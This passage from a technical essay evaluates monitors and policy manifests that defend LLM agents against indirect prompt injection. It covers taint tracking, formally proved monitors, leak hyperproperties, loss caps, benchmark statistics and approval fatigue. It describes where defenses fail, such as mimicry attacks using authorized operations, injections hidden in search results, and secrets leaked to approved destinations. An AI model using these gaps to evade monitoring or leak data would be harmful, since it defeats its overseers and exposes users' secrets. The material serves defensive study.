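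The taint rules cover sequences of steps. A process that opens a sensitive file, such as a password store, becomes tainted, as do the files it writes and the processes it starts. Command output goes back to the agent, so the agent soon becomes tainted too and stays tainted for the rest of the session. It may then send data freely only to addresses named in the user's request. If an address is only on the administrator's list, the language model decides whether to allow the transfer. If an agent reads a password, puts it in an archive and tries to upload the archive to a site that is only on that list, the upload would have to wait for the model's decision.

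This could also affect ordinary work. The instruction "Pay this week's invoices" does not name the bank, so if the owner marked the ledger as sensitive, the language model would have to approve every connection to the bank after the first lookup.

To test Argus, its designers built ORBIT, a benchmark with 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones in which agents run real shell commands. An attack succeeds if it produces a particular file or network event, regardless of what Argus reported. Each scenario ran five times per model, and a single success counted against the defense.

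| Model | Attacks that failed without Argus | Attacks that failed with Argus | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 72.1% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 43.2% | 63.1% | 27.9% |
| Mean | 45.5% | 74.1% | 8.1% |

The mean success rate of 74.1% includes attacks that the models refused on their own. Argus added 28.6 percentage points, roughly halving the number of successful attacks. The total for GPT-5.1 also appears to include 15 scenarios that the other totals leave out. Without them, it would be 55.9%, and the mean would be 72.8%.

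The results depend heavily on what an attack has to do. Some attacks involve visibly unusual operations, such as running an attacker's command, stealing credentials or leaking internal diagnostics. At least 73.3% of these failed against each model in each of the three suites. Other attacks, hidden in files, webpages and search results, use operations that resemble ordinary work, such as reading a file or fetching a page. Only 20% to 46.7% of these failed against GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2. Against Claude Opus 4.7, 100% again failed, but that model had refused nearly all of them without help.

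GPT-5.1 gives the clearest measure of what Argus itself contributes, because every attack in these six suites succeeded against it without a defense:

| Where the attack is or what it does | Attacks on GPT-5.1 that Argus stopped |
|---|---|
| Runs an attacker's command | 100% |
| Leaks internal diagnostics | 100% |
| Steals credentials | 73.3% |
| Hides in a file | 46.7% |
| Hides in a webpage | 46.7% |
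| Hides in search results | 20.0% |

One would expect this if mimicry is the main weakness. Argus also did poorly in six scenarios that tested its authorization rules directly. Half the attacks on GPT-5.1 failed with Argus, the same share as without it.

Argus also raised false alarms. With GLM-5.2, it flagged 12 of the 43 harmless scenarios, including all five that involved web content. Web tasks often lead an agent to addresses that the user never mentioned, and these can look the same whether they came from the task or an attacker. The agents usually recovered, and GLM-5.2 still completed 97.6% of its tasks, compared with 98.4% without Argus.

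In a comparison using GPT-5.1 on the same 126 attacks, CaMeL stopped 54.8% and Argus stopped 61.1%, a difference of eight scenarios. The difference in usefulness was much larger. Agents completed 77.0% of tasks with CaMeL and 98.2% with Argus, and CaMeL's false-positive rate was 4.7%, compared with 0% for Argus. The benchmark probably suits Argus better, because the agents used shell commands and CaMeL is designed for tools with clearly defined arguments. The result is still relevant to companies whose agents use a shell.

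Argus offers no guarantee against an attack that "completes entirely through authorized operations". One example is an agent that writes wrong content into a file the user asked it to edit, and another is the fraudulent €480 invoice. Taint tracking makes some harmful combinations of steps unauthorized, but it does not cover harm in which every action and every movement of data is permitted.

### Tether: proofs about every permitted sequence

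Argus uses a language model for unclear cases, whereas Tether makes every decision with fixed rules. Tether translates each command's system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and updates the labels after each action.

Fixed rules have the advantage that people can prove things about them. Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and proved seven guarantees for permitted sequences of any length. One is that secret data never reaches an outside server. Another is that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can no longer gain higher privileges. In the overlap test, each proof shows that P ∩ H is empty for the harm its guarantee rules out, without listing the states one by one.

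The proofs cover sequences of Tether's 11 actions, so they hold for a real computer only if Tether translates system calls correctly. Sistla and colleagues checked this by generating random chains of file operations and carrying them out in many different ways. They also had another language model try to get past the monitor in ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three rounds as they repaired the gaps it exposed. Repaired gaps stay closed, which is an advantage over rewording a language model's instructions, but testing ten tasks does not rule out other gaps.

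They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding agents. For comparison, they ran Claude Code's Auto Mode, a language-model monitor, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy written into its instructions:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs flagged, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
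| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts because it judged the command line, which does not show what a script will do. With Tether's policy, it raised fewer false alarms than Tether but applied the rules inconsistently and sometimes allowed connections to addresses that were not on the list.

Two features of the test favour Tether. First, the 344 attacks are only those whose actions Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other need a monitor that can interpret content, which no formal monitor can do. Second, they refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs and adjusting rules that blocked too much, so it may fit these benchmarks better than it would fit new tasks. The proofs do not depend on the benchmarks.

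Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from changes to protected files that the task had not called for, and seven from connections to undeclared servers. A cautious owner might want to know about both kinds. The other 17 came from reads of sensitive files, typically when an agent searched a whole disk for a word and opened every file, including secret ones. Tether could not detect whether the agent had learned anything from the secret files, so it treated the agent as if it had.

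### Why a single run cannot reveal a leak

Better engineering could reduce false alarms of this kind but could not eliminate them, because whether information has leaked is not a fact about one run. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, made this precise by treating a system as the set *T* of all its possible runs. A rule such as "never send anything over the network after reading a file" corresponds to a set *R* of acceptable runs. The system obeys the rule if

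*T* ⊆ *R*

and a monitor can check this one run at a time. Noninterference, a standard definition of secrecy, requires that secret inputs make no difference to what outsiders observe. For every run *t* of the system, there must be another run *t*′ with no secret inputs and the same public events:

∀*t* ∈ *T* ∃*t*′ ∈ *T*: secret(*t*′) = ∅ and public(*t*′) = public(*t*)

Whether run *t* is acceptable therefore depends on which other runs the system could have produced. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on whole sets of runs a hyperproperty, and every information-flow policy they examined was one.

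Suppose a supplier asks when the company will pay, and the accounts agent checks the bank balance before replying. One version of the agent always replies "Friday". Another replies "Friday" only if the balance is above €10,000, and otherwise replies "next month". When the balance is above €10,000, both versions read the same balance and send the same email, but only the second version's email reveals that the balance is above that amount. A monitor of single executions, the kind that Schneider's earlier result covers, cannot distinguish the two versions. Finkbeiner (2025) makes the general point in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that analysing information flow requires relating several executions to one another.

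To guarantee that it prevents the leak, the monitor has to refuse every email that might depend on the balance, including the harmless reply. Taint rules that follow the agent's whole context do this because they over-approximate the flow of information, treating every possible influence as an actual one. Tether does the same for programs. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, even if the script wrote something unrelated.

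Taint rules that follow only the data are less disruptive but give weaker protection. Costa and colleagues show that dynamic taint tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers data that flows directly into an output but not information that leaks through the choice between outputs. A fixed reply of "Friday" contains nothing computed from the balance, so it would pass, just as the 1 or the 0 did in Dongol's example. FIDES can also require the answers it releases to follow a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, which may be acceptable once, but ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

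Another approach is to supply the missing runs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) explains that many requirements of this kind cannot be monitored without further knowledge of the system, and proposes constructing extra runs to compare with the observed ones. NeuroTaint's test of replacing suspect content is similar. The company could run the accounts agent again with a false balance of €2,000 and compare the replies before sending either. This would expose the agent whose answer depends on the €10,000 threshold, but a false balance of €20,000 would not. A language model's answers also vary by chance, so a single difference would prove little.

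Removing runs from P can never break a rule about single runs, which is why Progent can safely accept any change that only narrows a policy. But it can break some hyperproperties, such as limits on information flow. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing. If someone removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. The overlap test would not detect this, because H is a set of harmful sequences and neither output is harmful in itself.

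## Estimating what a manifest leaves open

A manifest that lets an agent do useful work usually leaves some overlap between the permitted set P and the harmful set H. Three measures give the owner a rough idea of how much to worry about that overlap. Breadth counts the calls the manifest allows, coverage records which harmful goals it rules out, and worst-case permitted loss estimates the loss from the most damaging run it allows.

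In the examples below, the accounts agent works from a fixed copy of a ledger with 40 suppliers, and the owner has added a limit of 20 payments a day to the original manifest.

### Breadth

Wagner and Dean's average branching factor counts the potentially harmful system calls that a policy would accept next. It needs one change for tool calls, because most of what matters about a payment is in its arguments. Instead of counting each action once, we can count every combination of argument values that the manifest allows for it:

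*B* = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σₐ |*V*ₐ,₁| × |*V*ₐ,₂| × …

*T* is the number of steps in the run. The inner sum covers the potentially harmful actions *a* that the manifest allows at step *t*, and *V*ₐ,ᵢ is the set of values it accepts for argument *i*.

Only one of the accounts agent's three steps, the payment, can do damage. There are 40 possible payees and 50,000 possible amounts, from €0.01 to €500.00, so the manifest allows 2,000,000 payments and *B* is about 667,000. If the monitor accepts only the supplier the agent just looked up, *B* falls to about 16,700. If the amount must also match the invoice, one payment remains and *B* is 0.33, the same as when we counted actions alone.

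That last figure is misleading if the adversary writes the invoice. A dishonest supplier can choose any amount up to €500, and so can still cause any of 50,000 possible payments. Breadth should therefore count every call that a given adversary could cause, including calls whose arguments come from text the adversary controls.

Free text dominates the count. If the agent may send emails of 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, and changing the payment limits has almost no effect on the total. Such arguments are better reported separately as unlimited. Breadth also gives a payment of one cent the same weight as a payment of €500. Breadth is most useful for comparing two manifests for the same task, where a sudden increase may indicate over-declaration.

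### Coverage

To find out which harms remain possible, the owner can list the harmful goals that matter for the deployment and test whether the agent could reach each one without breaking the manifest:

| Harmful goal | Possible within the manifest? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an account outside the ledger | No | The monitor accepts only accounts in the fixed copy |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | The agent may not edit the ledger |
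| Send the ledger to an outsider | No | The agent may not send messages, provided that payments carry no free text |
| Pay a supplier for work it never did | Yes | The calls match those for an honest invoice |
| Pay an invoice twice | Yes | The agent may read the same invoice again |
| Pay more than the invoice asks | Yes | The only limit on the amount is €500 |
| Leave invoices unpaid | Yes | The agent may stop at any point |

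Coverage is the share of goals that the manifest rules out, here 3 of 7, or 43%. If the monitor also kept a list of paid invoices and compared each payment with the invoice total, coverage would rise to 5 of 7. But the percentage depends on how the owner divides up the goals. Splitting the first goal into ten, one for each kind of outside account, would raise coverage from 43% to 75% without making the company any safer, so the list of goals the manifest leaves open is more useful than the percentage.

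Wagner and Soto's overlap search can settle whether a manifest leaves a goal open if the goal depends only on a short history of actions. For other goals, a tester can send the necessary calls straight to the monitor, so the result doesn't depend on whether a model would have obeyed the attacker. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) scores defenses in a related way. Besides the usual attack success rate, it reports a second rate that counts an attack as unsuccessful if the policy denied every identifiable tool call that served the attacker's goal. Such a test can miss other routes to the same goal.

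Testers also need to check what actually happened, because a monitor's log records only its decisions. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, studied a coding agent that has to upload a status report to an approved service. An injected instruction tells it to send a secret to the same service. They ran 110 trials on a first set of tasks and 300 on a larger one, and inspected what the receiving server got:

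- A sandbox with no network access prevented all the harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second.
- When a separate program delivered uploads to approved addresses, the harmless uploads worked again, and so did the leaks.
- When that program also refused any upload containing a complete line from a sensitive file, all the harmless runs succeeded. Two attacks in the larger set still disclosed the secret in a form that the check did not cover.

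Singh and Srinivasa conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization". A coverage test that checked only whether the agent could contact an unapproved address would have missed these leaks. They also tried allowing only one exact text for the report, which blocked both attacks but also blocked both harmless variants with different formatting. Ignoring formatting differences let the harmless uploads through and still blocked the attacks, although these two experiments had only 16 runs in total.

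A monitor can keep an agent from a goal only if it checks every route to that goal. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including tool calls, direct network connections and jobs that run later. By their analysis, five of these paths avoid every kind of monitor placed above the operating-system kernel. Their experiments tested only four of the 15 paths, so much of the analysis rests on reasoning about the designs, but the list is a good starting point for a coverage test.

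### Worst-case permitted loss

For harms that the manifest cannot rule out, the owner can ask how much the worst permitted run would cost:

*L*max = max {loss(*s*) : *s* ∈ P}

With 20 payments a day of at most €500 each, the most the accounts agent can pay out in a day is

20 × €500 = €10,000

This bound holds even if every payment is malicious. It does not depend on how the adversary words an invoice or on whether the agent has a forbidden aim of its own, so it is much more robust than a success rate from a benchmark. But it requires a monitor that counts every payment, including those whose confirmation never arrived, and a counter that the agent cannot reset.

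The bound also grows with the number of agents that keep separate counters and the number of days before anyone checks the bank statement. Two such agents could pay out €20,000 a day, and one agent could pay out €50,000 in a five-day week if nobody checks until Friday. The owner can tighten the bound by basing the daily limit on honest spending. If a normal day's invoices come to €3,000, a daily limit of €4,000 would cut the worst case by 60% and rarely block a legitimate payment.

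Some harms have no such bound. A single permitted message can leak a password or a customer list, and the damage depends on what the recipient does with it. Limiting the number of messages doesn't help much, because the first may be enough. Limiting their content only slows the leak, since even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret over time. The damage from deleting the only copy of a file or giving someone else access to a system has no natural limit in euros either. It is safer to keep such secrets, files and system permissions out of the agent's reach.

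### What a benchmark score can establish

One successful attack in a test proves that P ∩ H is not empty. A test with no successful attacks proves much less. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 199, the bound is about 1.5%. Zingrillo and colleagues reported no successes in 199 attack cases against COBRA, but those cases came from 101 tasks, and several attacks on one task are likely to fail for the same reason. Singh and Srinivasa make this point about their own results, warning that repeated runs of the same tasks are not independent samples. The same problem affects a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). None of 720 attacks succeeded, but they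 consisted of 72 scenarios that an outside company ran ten times each. If we count each task or scenario as a single trial, the bounds rise considerably:

| Result with no successes | Bound if every run is independent | Bound if each task counts once |
|---|---|---|
| COBRA, all attacks | 1.5% (199 runs) | 2.9% (101 tasks) |
| COBRA, attacks on expired permissions | 26% (10 runs) | At least 26% |
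| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.4% (720 runs) | 4.1% (72 scenarios) |

Even the larger bounds apply only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as those in the test, and an adversary who adapts draws from a different one. If 1% of a benchmark's attacks succeed, an adversary who can tell which ones they are needs only one attempt. An average across kinds of attack is misleading for the same reason. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* reports a mean of 74.1% for Argus, but an adversary may be able to choose the kind of attack that Argus stops least often. The attacks in the auto-mode test were tuned against an older Claude model outside the test, so they were not adapted to the system being tested.

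Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding environments. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate after a hundred would have been 99%, so some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others. Still, a defender who looked only at the first attempt would have badly underestimated the danger.

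Defenses usually score worse, often much worse, once the attacker can adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and reached rates above 90% against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap. Each defense's worst attack success rate, averaged across seven defenses on one small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. That comparison probably overstates the gap, because the paper ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 cases picked as vulnerable. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that every model it attacked became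 less resistant as the attacking model became more capable.

Most of these defenses rely on a model to recognize or resist hostile text. A manifest with fixed rules may hold up better, since rewording an instruction doesn't change which account a payment goes to. Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent, the system that lets policies narrow automatically. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to fool the model that updates Progent's policies succeeded even less often, at 2.6%, perhaps because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues used one attack template and a weak agent, and they did not try attacks that use only authorized tools, the case that matters most for mimicry. Toyoda and colleagues call this study the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. They overlook the tests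 that Progent's own designers ran, but such tests are certainly few.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports putting checks outside the model. An adaptive attacker eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself, but extracted nothing in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked the model's replies before delivery. Ordinary code can still miss attacks if its check is too narrow. Two attacks got past Singh and Srinivasa's code because it searched only for complete lines.

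### When nearly every session is harmless

Attacks make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of ordinary work, which makes a monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the problem using a medical test. In its example, the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because healthy people are so common that false positives far outnumber true positives.

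Let *I* mean that an adversary has attacked a session and *A* that the monitor raises an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A* | not *I*)]

Suppose adversaries attack one session in 10,000, and the monitor detects 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions:

- There are 100 attacks, and the monitor detects 90.
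- There are 999,900 harmless sessions, and the monitor flags 9,999.

Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, or about one in 112. Detecting every attack would improve this only to one in 101. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make almost half the alarms real. Axelsson therefore calls the false-alarm rate the factor that limits an intrusion detector's performance.

The same calculation makes some good results look weaker when attacks are rare. When Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs, 82% of Tether's alarms were real. With the same error rates but only one attack in 10,000 sessions, a person reading the alarms would find that only about one in 470 was real.

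A false-positive rate also depends on the unit being counted. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of individual tool calls would, if its errors were independent, flag 26% of harmless sessions with 30 calls each. Axelsson's example is a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If every ten records count as one event, a detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson thought that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off, and cited research on industrial plants suggesting that operators lose faith in a device even when half its alarms are real.

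The harm from false alarms depends on how many sessions are monitored. At the 1% rate, a company that runs 20 accounts sessions a day would get about one false alarm a week, which the owner could probably check. A provider that monitors a million sessions a day would get almost 10,000 a day. If the monitor blocks actions instead of reporting them, each false alarm also interrupts somebody's honest work.

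### Caps and expiry dates

If adversaries can get past the monitor and people cannot check every alarm, the owner needs to limit the harm a permitted run can do. Caps do this most reliably, because they don't depend on recognizing an attack.

Caps also block legitimate payments, such as a €620 repair bill, and an adversary can exploit them. A supplier who sends 20 tiny invoices in the morning could use up the day's payments and leave everyone else unpaid. A separate cap for each supplier would prevent this and limit what one dishonest supplier could take, although an agent with a forbidden aim could still spend every supplier's allowance.

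An expiry date limits how long a bad manifest can do damage, but not how quickly. The accounts agent could make all 20 payments in the first minute. If the company's software renews the manifest every morning without anyone looking at it, the worst-case loss grows to €220,000 after 22 working days. Expiry helps most when somebody has to check the previous day's work before the manifest is renewed. Single-use approvals, as in Jing's design, close a related gap.

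### Reversible actions

The owner could have the bank hold each payment for a day. This leaves the worst case at €10,000, because the fraud might go unnoticed, but it lowers the expected loss. If someone would catch 60% of the fraudulent payments during the delay, a day of nothing but fraud would cost €4,000 on average. The delay helps only if someone checks the payments using information the monitor lacked, such as whether the work was done.

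File changes are easier to reverse than messages, because the system can keep old versions of a file, but the agent cannot take back a message once somebody has read it. An owner can use this difference to decide where to focus attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

### Human approval

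A person asked to approve each action could catch harm that the rules permit, but may develop approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

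Anthropic got better evidence from a controlled study. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells that reviewer, so it has an interest in the comparison. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so people may do better in real life. These caveats don't explain the decline during a session as easily.

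People did better in a smaller study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. The tasks and participants differed from Anthropic's, but how rarely unwanted actions appeared may explain part of the gap. Yan's participants met one every two or three prompts, while Anthropic's testers met one in a whole session. If so, people become less alert under the conditions Axelsson described.

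Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This is close to asking ordinary users to write a manifest. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran, they approved 133. It isn't clear why they were more permissive than the first group, but perhaps having written rules made them trust the system more.

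For the accounts agent, approval is more useful against a spree than against a single fraud. Suppose the owner notices a bad payment 13.6% of the time, independently each time, and stops the agent after catching one. If all 20 payments of €500 are malicious, an average of about six will go through, costing €3,000. If fatigue lowers the rate to 5%, about 12 will go through, costing €6,100. The fraudulent €480 invoice, arriving alone, gets past the owner 86% to 95% of the time. The true figure may well be higher, because a fraudulent invoice from a listed supplier looks less alarming than a dangerous command.

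The prompt's content also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, users had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to their files. A payment prompt that shows only a supplier and an amount has the same fault. Also showing the delivery note, or that there wasn't one, would give the owner a reason to stop.

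Fewer prompts should help as well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They seem to read plans more closely, although many of those rejections may be about quality rather than safety. But a plan that says "pay this week's invoices" doesn't contain the amounts, because the agent hasn't read the invoices yet.

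Some software reduces prompts by turning an approval into a lasting permission, which is risky if the user approved out of fatigue. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so a record of repeated approvals may not show what they wanted. Software that widens a manifest on that evidence would over-declare. The accounts agent's owner would probably do better to let small routine payments through under the daily cap and review only those that lack a delivery note or go to a supplier the company hasn't paid for months.
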